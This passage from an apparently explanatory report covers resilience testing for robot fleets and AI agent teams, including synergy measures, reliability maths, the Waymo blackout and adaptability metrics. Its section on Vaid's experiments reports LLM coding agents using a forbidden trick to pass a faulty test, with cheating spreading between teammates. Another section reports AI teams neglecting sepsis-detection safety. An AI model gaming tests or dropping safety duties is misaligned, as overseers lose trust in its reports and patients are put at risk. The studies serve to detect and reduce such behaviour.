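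Before the robots move, the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. Learning that robot A went left doesn't reduce that entropy, because robot B is still equally likely to go either way.

| What the tester knows | Information about the outcome |
|---|---|
| A's choice | 0 bits |
| B's choice | 0 bits |
| Both choices | 1 bit |

If left is 0 and right is 1, the outcome is the parity of the two bits (whether their sum is even or odd). Each robot's log alone looks like a series of coin tosses, but the two logs together determine the outcome of every encounter.

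Information that the parts provide only jointly is called synergy. Redundancy is information that each part provides by itself, and unique information comes from one part only. Partial information decomposition splits the total into these pieces:

*I*(*A*, *B*; *Y*) = redundancy + unique to *A* + unique to *B* + synergy.

Rosas and colleagues apply this to prediction over time. They call a large-scale feature causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. They prove that a system has such a feature exactly when its parts carry synergistic information about its future. In their simplest example, every part is a random bit, but the parity of the whole set stays the same from one step to the next with some probability. If that probability is 0.9, the present parity gives 0.53 bits of information about the next parity, although no single part's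 present state helps predict the next state of any part.

The number of pieces grows so fast that the full decomposition is intractable for six or more parts, according to Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. For larger systems, Rosas and colleagues offer a shortcut. The tester picks a large-scale feature *V*, measures how well it predicts itself, and subtracts what each part *X*ⱼ predicts about it:

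Ψ = *I*(*V* now; *V* later) − Σ *I*(*X*ⱼ now; *V* later).

A positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence. In the Game of Life, Rosas and colleagues set up collisions between moving patterns on a grid of 225 cells, took the types of pattern present as *V*, and found a Ψ of 0.58. They also simulated flocks of ten birds, with the centre of the flock as *V*. Ψ was positive only when the birds avoided one another moderately. When avoidance was strong, the birds scattered and the centre became hard to predict. Without avoidance, they circled so regularly that the predictive information from the individual birds, added together, exceeded that from the flock's centre.

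A negative Ψ is inconclusive because the subtraction counts shared information once for every part that has it. Suppose ten robots all store the same one-bit signal, which never changes, and the parity of another set of bits also persists. A feature combining the signal and the parity has 2 bits of information about its own future. Each robot's copy of the signal provides 1 of those bits, so Ψ = 2 − 10 = −8, even though the parity is perfectly emergent. The shortcut therefore tends to miss emergence in systems with many backup copies, which engineers often add for resilience.

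Synergy can also be positive when the parts do not interact. Suppose two robots work in different buildings and never interact, and each is equally likely to deliver a parcel or fail to. The total number of parcels delivered has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and each robot's result alone provides 0.5 bits about it, so at least 0.5 bits are synergy. Synergy shows that an outcome depends on the parts jointly. To find out whether interaction is responsible, a tester needs a control in which the parts do not respond to each other.

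The amount of synergy measured also depends on which definition of redundancy the tester uses. For example, an alarm might sound only when two independent sensors both trip, each of which has a 50% chance of tripping. A common definition gives 0.50 bits of synergy for this alarm, while another method, which Riedl and Rosas work through, gives 0.31 bits. They acknowledge that some of the properties researchers want from such a measure are incompatible, so no definition is best for every purpose.

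### Ten language models guess a number

The most thorough attempt to find this kind of emergence in AI agents is Riedl's (2025) experiment in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn after each round only whether the total was too high or too low.

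Agents that all behave alike usually get stuck. If ten agents' guesses must add up to 87 and everyone searches by halving the range, they all guess 25, then 12, 6 and 9, and soon alternate between 8 (total 80) and 9 (total 90). To reach 87, seven agents have to guess 9 while three guess 8, so they need to take different roles without discussing it.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents with each of three prompts, using GPT-4.1, now an older model. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended the halving strategy. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt included the characters and asked each agent to consider what the others might guess and adjust to complement them.

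To separate coordination from coincidence, Riedl compared the records with shuffled copies. One shuffle swapped guesses among agents within a round, which destroys stable roles, and another rearranged short blocks of time. Riedl also used a baseline of simple programs that only halved the range, regardless of what the others did.

Across all the groups, Ψ was above its shuffled baseline with every prompt. But only about 3.5% of groups passed the test individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The results are therefore evidence of a small shift across hundreds of groups, and an operator could not have used the test to tell whether a particular group was coordinating.

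Riedl also measured synergy between pairs of agents, and how much three agents together revealed about the group's next error. For one check in the table, Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
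| Three agents predict the group's next error | no (*p* = 0.97) | no (*p* = 0.85) | yes (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| Synergy at three levels, steady trends removed | yes (*p* = 0.0004) | yes (*p* = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶) | no (*p* = 0.99) |
| Synergy at three levels, compared with the simple programs | no (*p* = 0.999) | no (*p* = 0.90) | yes (*p* = 0.025) |

The second row shows the clearest result. With the theory-of-mind prompt, the agents' guesses became informative about where the group was heading. Three agents' guesses gave almost no more information than the best pair's, so Riedl attributes this stability to alignment between pairs rather than complex synergy among many agents.

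The last two rows show opposite results for which groups had synergy. Riedl considers the comparison with simple programs stricter because it removes whatever agents would produce by following the feedback independently, which is a good reason to prefer it. Still, the finding is fragile, because changing the baseline reverses the result for all three prompts.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, so better coordination did not clearly improve results. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (*p* = 0.014). Riedl tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by increasing synergy, and the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

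Riedl describes the theory-of-mind groups as having settled into a deep basin of attraction. Resilience depends on whether the groups would return to that basin after a disturbance, but the experiment didn't include one. Replacing an agent halfway through a game, or sending one agent false feedback, would have tested this directly.

Four other older models gave mixed results. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, succeeded in only 5.5% to 14% of games, although agents in at least 80% of the groups had measurably different habits, so different habits alone are evidently not enough. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles without answering, because they couldn't reconcile the halving strategy with feedback that depended on other agents. Riedl made them more reliable by telling them to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered more than once.

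### Is the emergence in the system or in the measure?

Language model researchers have argued over a different use of the word "emergent". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. When adding three-digit numbers, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

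Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many such jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, the steps succeed independently, and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. Its score is then the success rate per step, *p*, raised to the tenth power:

| Success per step | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
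| Success on the whole task | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Steady improvement on each step of a task looks like a sudden jump in success on the whole task, and more so when the task has more steps. Over a hundred steps, raising the success rate per step from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the success rate on the whole task from less than 1% to 37%. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth.

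The argument is right about what a jump can prove, but the jump still matters to users. A customer who needs all ten steps gets a working service at 0.95 and a nearly useless one at 0.80. A deadline in a resilience test can have the same effect. If a fleet's recovery time improves steadily from 11 seconds to 9, its result under a ten-second limit changes suddenly from fail to pass.

Schaeffer and colleagues also accepted that some jumps might be genuine, and later work has not ruled this out. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows their advice to use continuous measures of what happens inside a model, and still reports abrupt changes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes the claim that the abilities disappear when the metric changes.

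In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that emergence requires a new, simpler description that predicts what a system will do without tracking its parts. Engineers, for example, can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows without following each molecule. Because such a description can become available gradually, neither a jump nor a smooth curve in performance settles whether emergence has occurred. The authors therefore want evidence of how a network is organised internally, as well as evidence that it performs the task.

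This standard is demanding, but it seems right for a tester who wants to rely on a simple model of a fleet. If "working or gridlocked" predicts the fleet's future as well as the positions of all its robots do, the tester can monitor one variable instead of hundreds. Krakauer and colleagues also point out a difficulty with machines, which is that engineers design them so that users can ignore the details. A simple description may therefore exist because engineers built it in.

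Riedl and Rosas argue that their criterion avoids the dispute because synergy doesn't depend on how anyone scores performance. It does depend on other choices, such as what counts as a part. In the corridor example, treating the two robots as a single part makes the synergy vanish, because that part provides the whole bit by itself. Riedl and Rosas accept that theory doesn't determine the choice of parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure, and in their reporting checklist they ask for at least one alternative for several of these.

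The relation between the two robots' choices in the corridor is the same whoever measures it, but the amount of emergence in bits depends partly on how the system is described. A result that holds under several reasonable descriptions deserves some confidence. By that test, Riedl's finding about prediction from three agents is better supported than the findings about synergy.

### What a tester can learn from a high value

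None of these measures distinguishes good behaviour from bad. Swapping "pass" and "block" in the corridor example changes none of the numbers, so a fleet that has learned to jam corridors could score the same as one that has learned to keep them clear.

The tester can account for harm by choosing a harmful outcome as the target, such as the number of corridors blocked ten minutes later. If each robot's log alone provides almost no information about that number but the combined logs provide a lot, alarms on individual robots will miss the problem, and the operator needs an alarm that covers the whole fleet. This is useful to know before deployment, even if the exact number of bits is doubtful.

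Estimating synergy takes a lot of data, and small samples tend to inflate the estimates. Synergy is therefore better suited to comparing two versions of a system over many simulated runs than to judging one fleet on one day. A fall in entropy is easier to calculate and could be used as a live alert for someone to check what the robots are doing.

Synergy may also help a tester decide where to inject faults. Riedl and Rosas argue that redundancy makes a system robust, while synergy is efficient but fragile. In the corridor, a controller that loses contact with one robot loses its only bit of information about the outcome, whereas it would lose nothing if both robots reported the same fact. Riedl and Rosas also describe an experiment by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues in which disabling the high-synergy components of language models harmed performance on complex tasks disproportionately, compared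 with disabling redundant ones. A tester who finds high synergy in a fleet could likewise remove one robot or data link at a time and count the failed deliveries.

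## How failures spread among interacting systems

Removing one robot from a large fleet often does little harm, because the others can take over its deliveries. But having replaceable members may not be enough to make a large group resilient. Researchers who work on robot swarms, large groups of robots with no central controller, have often claimed that it is. Winfield and Nembrini observed in *Safety in Numbers* that these researchers less often supported the claim with analysis or experiments.

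### When more robots help

Reliability engineers call such a group a *k*-out-of-*n* system, which works as long as at least *k* of its *n* members do. If each member works with probability *r* and they fail independently, the probability of success is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *r*ⁱ (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* members work. Suppose a job needs 90% of the robots. With ten robots that each work with probability 0.95, the fleet succeeds if nine or ten of them work:

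10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05 + 0.95¹⁰ = 0.91.

The same calculation for other cases gives these probabilities of success:

| Probability that each robot works | 10 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

In a large group, the share of robots that work is nearly always close to *r*. Adding robots therefore makes success more likely if *r* is above the share the job needs, and less likely if it is below. If the job needed only half of the robots, even a group of ten with *r* = 0.85 would succeed more than 99.8% of the time.

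### Failures with a shared cause

Robots that run the same software may not fail independently. Suppose each robot's 5% chance of failure comes entirely from a defect that stops the whole fleet at once. The fleet then succeeds 95% of the time, whether it has 10 robots or 100. With independent failures, the fleet of 100 would fail about once in 87 jobs, but with the shared defect it fails once in 20. Testing one robot can't distinguish the two cases, because the robot fails 5% of the time in both.

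Shared failures can improve the odds of success. With *r* = 0.85, a hundred robots that all fail together succeed 85% of the time, compared with 10% if they fail independently. But when they all fail together, no robots are left running, whereas a fleet with independent failures would usually still have about 85.

Real fleets have both kinds of failure. If a shared fault stops everything with probability *q*, the probability of success is (1 − *q*) × *P*. When *q* = 0.02, the probability of success cannot exceed 0.98, however many spare robots the operator buys.

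Waymo's robotaxis show that a shared defect does not always make systems fail at the same time. After incidents in April and May 2026, the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars that could drive into freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the US road safety regulator believed all of them had the defect, but describes only six cases in Phoenix and others involving seven cars around San Francisco. Cars encounter roadworks a few at a time, while a blackout can knock out hundreds of traffic signals at once. To estimate *q*, a tester has to look for triggers that affect many members at once.

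An operator can also repair a whole fleet quickly with a software update, if the update works. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, investigators are examining whether an update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing lights, because most of the violations came after Waymo deployed it. In November 2026, after more construction-zone incidents, California barred all of Waymo's cars from its freeways, so no car in the fleet could replace another for freeway driving there.

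### When a broken robot holds the others back

The formula also assumes that a failed robot merely stops contributing. Bjerknes and Winfield tested this in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013) with ten small wheeled robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light was visible or blocked by another robot, but not the beacon's direction. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference slowly moved the swarm towards the beacon. The movement is emergent and needs at least five robots.

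Bjerknes and Winfield disabled robots on purpose and timed how long the swarm took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each case:

| Failure | Average time |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 s |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 s, but the swarm reached the beacon in only six runs |

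A robot that has completely failed is just an obstacle to the rest of the swarm. A robot that can't move but still sends signals is more harmful because it keeps attracting its neighbours, which holds the swarm in place and sometimes traps working robots beside it. A tester who only switches robots off will miss this second kind of failure.

Larger swarms take longer to escape. The swarm's width grows with the square root of the number of robots *N*, and its speed falls with the square root of *N*, so the time it needs to move half its width grows in proportion to *N*. Scaling from the 879 seconds for ten robots gives an estimate of 87.9 × *N* seconds.

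For 40 robots, that comes to 3,516 seconds, or about an hour. If a robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, its chance of surviving that hour is

e^(−3,516 ÷ 28,800) = 0.885.

Bjerknes and Winfield assume that the swarm needs 90% of its robots, so 0.885 is just below the threshold, and the *k*-out-of-*n* formula gives a reliability of about 0.5. A swarm of ten robots would have a reliability of 0.97. Tripling the average running time to 24 hours increases the size of the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 from 20 robots to 70.

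These sizes are rough. The 90% requirement comes from trials with ten robots and, as Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge, may not hold for larger swarms. The eight hours come from records of other robots. The sizes also assume that every failed robot anchors the swarm. If failed robots stopped working completely instead, the swarm could lose two in ten and escape faster, and by the same calculation each robot's chance of survival would stay above the required 80% up to about 166 robots. The general argument is stronger than the numbers. If a swarm repairs itself more slowly as it grows, while failures become more frequent, it must eventually stop working. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) also cites earlier findings that partly failed robots can significantly degrade a swarm, and that swarms therefore need active ways to deal with faults.

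### Hubs, attacks and cascades

Many systems depend on some members more than others. Network scientists represent members as nodes and the connections between them as links. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) examines scale-free networks, in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many. These networks tolerate random failures unusually well but are extremely vulnerable to attacks on their hubs.

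In an extreme case, a fleet of 99 robots communicates only through one dispatch computer. If one of the 100 nodes fails at random, there is a 1% chance that it is the computer, in which case none of the robots can communicate. An attacker can choose the computer every time. A tester should therefore remove nodes both at random and in order of importance, and report the results separately.

This kind of test shows only whether the remaining nodes are still connected. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review by Albert and Barabási, acknowledges that error tolerance almost always has a dynamical side, which the review leaves out. Connected nodes can still fail in a cascade, where each failure puts more load on the others.

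Systems with the same spare capacity can survive different numbers of failures, depending on how they redistribute the work. Suppose ten servers each run at 80% of capacity. If one fails and the other nine share its work equally, they run at 89%. After a second failure the remaining eight are exactly full, and a third failure overloads the rest. If the servers instead form a ring and a failed server passes its work only to its two neighbours, one failure pushes both neighbours to 120%. They fail in turn, and the whole ring goes down. If the servers in the ring started at 60% of capacity, the neighbours would reach only 90% and the failure would not spread.

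Robotaxis had a small cascade of failures in July 2026. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and then blocked traffic for hours.

Gao, Barzel and Barabási (2016), in *Universal resilience patterns in complex networks*, found a way to estimate when a whole network will collapse without solving an equation for every node. They replace the nodes with one average node, whose state *x* follows

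d*x*/d*t* = *F*(*x*) + β*G*(*x*, *x*).

*F* describes how a node behaves alone, *G* describes the effect of a neighbour, and β summarises how the nodes are connected. If nodes support one another and β falls below a critical value, the network passes a tipping point and its healthy state disappears. When all links are two-way and equally strong, β is the average of the squared number of links per node, divided by the average number of links per node.

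A hub with nine spokes has β = (81 + 9) ÷ (9 + 9) = 5. Losing a spoke lowers it to 4.5, but losing the hub lowers it to 0. A ring of ten nodes starts with a β of only 2, and losing any node lowers it to 1.875. The hub gives the first network both its strength and its weakness. (Ten nodes are enough to show the arithmetic, but the approximation is meant for large networks.)

The method works best when all the nodes follow the same kind of equation and have positive effects on one another. Some ecosystems fit that description reasonably well, but a fleet that combines cars, servers and remote staff fits it poorly. For such a fleet, simulating the cascade directly is probably safer.

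### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Structure also matters in teams of AI agents. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of six systems on four kinds of task, with mistakes inserted into agents' responses. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directs two others that also communicate with each other. It fell by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures, a one-way chain and a line of agents with two-way links. The hierarchy may have done better because the two subordinates can correct each other. Letting agents challenge one another's work, or adding an inspector to correct messages, recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

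Correcting an error doesn't always stop it from spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code for problems that included a faulty test. They could pass the test only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

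Only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when working alone. In teams, a shared record listed what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

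Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat on record probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. The sentence is a shared cause, like a software defect, while copying from teammates is contagion. Both can occur in the same team, and they need different remedies.

In another experiment, a reviewer caught almost every cheat, approving only 1 of 172. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, where it was nearly always labelled "rejected". The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Hiding rejected work from other agents might therefore help more than labelling it.

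To see how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Of the planted agents, one always cheated and 64 were always honest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

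The planted cheater can't explain all of this directly. It had six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose, so most of the first 11% had not seen its code. Seeing honest teammates fail may also have led agents to cheat. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did after seeing an empty record. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a result from one task is weak evidence of how contagious cheating will be on another.

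Warnings and replacing agents both reduced cheating. In one team experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but the number fell to 12 after a warning from one honest agent and to 2 after warnings from two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

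Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mixing such agents into a team might slow the spread of cheating, but Vaid's networks contained only Luna. Operators also cannot assume that all of one company's models will resist, since Vaid cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

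### When every agent does its own part

A team can also fail when none of its members is faulty. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000, while discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of the 28, and even a program that treated nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

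The teams mostly gave up more safety than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught fell by about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, by 36 for Opus 4.7, and by only 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview lost the least, at 3 points, while the other models lost 12 to 17. Testing a single agent, or testing the team on a different task, therefore gives little idea of how the team will behave.

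Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it once they noticed. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours.

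A weakness of that analysis is that the labelling of behaviours in the transcripts was done by another Claude model, which had access to each run's final score. This could have influenced how thoroughly it searched, even though it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Tests of the remedies provide better evidence because the researchers changed the teams directly. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to edit any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points. Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap. We would expect these results if agents tend to leave a shared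 duty to others.

A safety lead is also a hub, but all the agents in these experiments were cooperative, so the results don't show what happens when the lead is faulty. A tester could find out by injecting mistakes into the lead's work and seeing whether any coder objects.

### Waymo's cars in the blackout

In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, every Waymo car followed the same confirmation rule and depended on the same remote staff. In a filing to its state regulator the following month, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest needed someone to retrieve the car.

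KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, both mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. They reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were there. Waymo also points out that the count includes stops in ordinary traffic. That objection is fair, but the company gave no figure for a normal Saturday, which would have shown how much ordinary stops added to the count.

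*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) count 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency considers this an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also found at least four incidents in which first responders moved self-driving cars, while Waymo knew of two.

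Waymo said that notable trouble with dark signals began only at about 5 p.m. But when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., they found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. Both accounts could be true if the fire scene, rather than a dark signal, had stopped the car, since Waymo's claim covers only trouble with signals.

From about 5 p.m., the failure spread well beyond the cars:

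- Waiting cars blocked streets. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. got stuck behind one and arrived 40 minutes late.
- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One waited for most of a 53-minute call.
- The dispatchers lost this time on a day when emergency calls were about 40% above average.

Waymo stopped taking passengers at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Ending the ride service did not immediately clear the cars already on the streets.

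The remote staff were a small hub that all the cars depended on, so having hundreds of working cars was no protection. According to KQED, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country in March 2026. Even if that many had all been on duty and helping only San Francisco, simultaneous requests from 9% of the 829 cars there would have formed a queue.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars ask for help less often. These changes should help in another blackout, but they would not be enough if an emergency also cut wireless communications, because the cars could then get no remote help. Smith raised this possibility after the blackout.

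Regulators responded mainly with rules about emergencies. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. Companies must also report immobilised cars. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

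On 14 August, the state approved an expansion of Waymo's service. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout as an example of how stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the protest as outside the scope of the review, since safe operation on public roads is the DMV's responsibility. The approval therefore doesn't show that the commission examined the risk and found it acceptable.

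San Francisco had asked for something closer to a resilience test, with emergency plans that scale with the size of the fleet and joint exercises to try them out, on the road if necessary. Such an exercise could combine a blackout with an order to clear a zone, then repeat the scenario in simulation with more and more cars. One car might leave the zone in seconds, while 200 cars that all need remote help at once might still be there an hour later.

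## Measuring adaptability

During the San Francisco blackout, a Waymo car had two main responses to a dark traffic signal: treat it as a four-way stop or ask a person. Under the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956, a regulator such as the car needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that call for different ones.

### How many responses a system needs

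Suppose the delivery fleet faces four equally common disturbances, and each needs its own response:

| Disturbance | Response that works |
|---|---|
| Blocked corridor | Take another route |
| Jammed lift | Use the ramp |
| Flat battery | Send a spare robot |
| Forged order | Check with the dispatcher |

If the programmers leave out the ramp, the fleet can deal with at most 75% of disturbances, however fast or clever its planning is. If taking another route also got the robots past a jammed lift, three responses would be enough. A tester therefore has to count the different responses that the disturbances require, which may be fewer than the number of disturbances.

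A fleet with enough responses can still pick the wrong one. Suppose it has all four, but its sensors report both a blocked corridor and a jammed lift as a stopped robot. If it has time for only one attempt, it must guess which response to use, and it will be right half the time. It then handles 75% of disturbances again, so the missing sensor does as much harm as the missing ramp.

The law applies to a fixed repertoire, but some adaptive systems can add to theirs. *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems*, by Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, reports on a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where one working group discussed such systems. The group imagined a controller that copes with a known range of disturbances, and a second controller that looks for a replacement for the first when a disturbance falls outside that range. It proposed judging the second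 controller by how far it widens the set of available solutions and how well it searches that set.

### Switching adaptation off

The most direct way to find out what adaptation contributes is to run the same test with it on and off. The tester should also do this without a disturbance, because adaptation can cost something in calm conditions. Here are some invented delivery rates per hour:

| | Adaptation off | Adaptation on |
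|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 300 | 294 |
| Corridor blocked | 220 | 280 |

Adaptation gains 60 deliveries an hour when a corridor is blocked and loses 6 otherwise. If a corridor is blocked for a share *p* of the time, the gains and losses balance when 60*p* = 6(1 − *p*), or at about 9%. The DCAS study described earlier compared two ways of adapting, so it couldn't show whether either was better than not adapting.

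Something closer to an on/off comparison comes from Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2018 for systems that keep learning while in use. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team led by SRI International trained a program on small combat and gathering tasks in the game StarCraft II. The scores below measure retention. Zero means the program did as well on a task later as it did at first, and a negative score means it forgot.

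| | Each task in one long block | Tasks in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −3.4 | −8.2 |
| Lifelong learner | −5.7 | −5.4 |
| Lifelong learner with change detection | −0.5 | −1.9 |

The basic lifelong learner forgot more than the ordinary one in the first set-up and less in the second. It replayed earlier experience in a "sleep phase" that began on a fixed schedule. Both scores came much closer to zero when a detector started the sleep phase in response to a change of task. Baker and colleagues call this improvement significant, but the standard errors in their table don't support that. The improvement in the first column is 5.2 points, with a standard error of about 5.

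### Settling time and overshoot

Settling time is how long performance takes to come within a chosen distance of its target and stay there. Requiring performance to stay there closes the loophole in the DCAS deadline.

Suppose a corridor has 40 robots too many. In each round, the controller measures the excess and moves *k* times that number elsewhere, so the next excess is (1 − *k*) times the last one. The tester counts the corridor as settled when it stays within 5 robots of the target. The last column gives the overshoot, which is how far the count goes past the target, as a percentage of the initial excess.

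| *k* | Excess after each round | Settling time | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40, 20, 10, 5 | 3 rounds | none |
| 1 | 40, 0, 0, 0 | 1 round | none |
| 1.5 | 40, −20, 10, −5 | 3 rounds | 50% |
| 2.5 | 40, −60, 90, −135 | never | 150%, then growing |

The first and third controllers settle equally fast, but the third leaves the corridor 20 robots short along the way. In the last row, adaptation itself turns a modest excess into growing swings until the fleet runs out of robots to move. Such overcorrection can arise by accident. For example, if two control loops each detect the excess and correct all of it, *k* is 2 and the corridor swings indefinitely between 40 robots too many and 40 too few.

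One of the Dagstuhl groups applied these measures to a robot in a hospital's emergency waiting room, measuring performance as patients served per hour. The group also added a minimum acceptable level and measured how far performance falls below it, for how long, and the area between the performance curve and that minimum. These additions matter in a hospital, where a brief but deep drop could be worse than slow settling.

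For AI agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, list a measure of oscillation called the loop rate:

loop rate = 1 − (number of different actions or states ÷ number of steps).

An agent that alternates between two settings for ten steps has a loop rate of 0.8, and so does an agent that correctly checks a queue nine times while waiting for it to clear and then takes one new action. A tester therefore has to look at what the agent was repeating before treating a high value as a fault.

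### Getting better with each shock

The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that gain from shocks and volatility. The Dagstuhl participants settled on a narrower meaning, a system's ability to improve its own resilience while it runs. One group proposed measuring this by using settling times and similar quantities to score resilience over a period, then comparing that score with the next period's. Informally, this makes antifragility the first derivative of resilience.

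Suppose two systems go through the same shock five times, with these settling times in seconds:

| Shock | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 34 |
| System B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |

If losses are proportional to settling time, B has lost less so far, although only A has improved. If A stays at 5 seconds and B at 6, their totals will be equal after nine shocks, at 54 seconds each, and A's total will be lower from the tenth shock on. An operator should probably choose B if they expect one such shock a year and A if they expect one every day.

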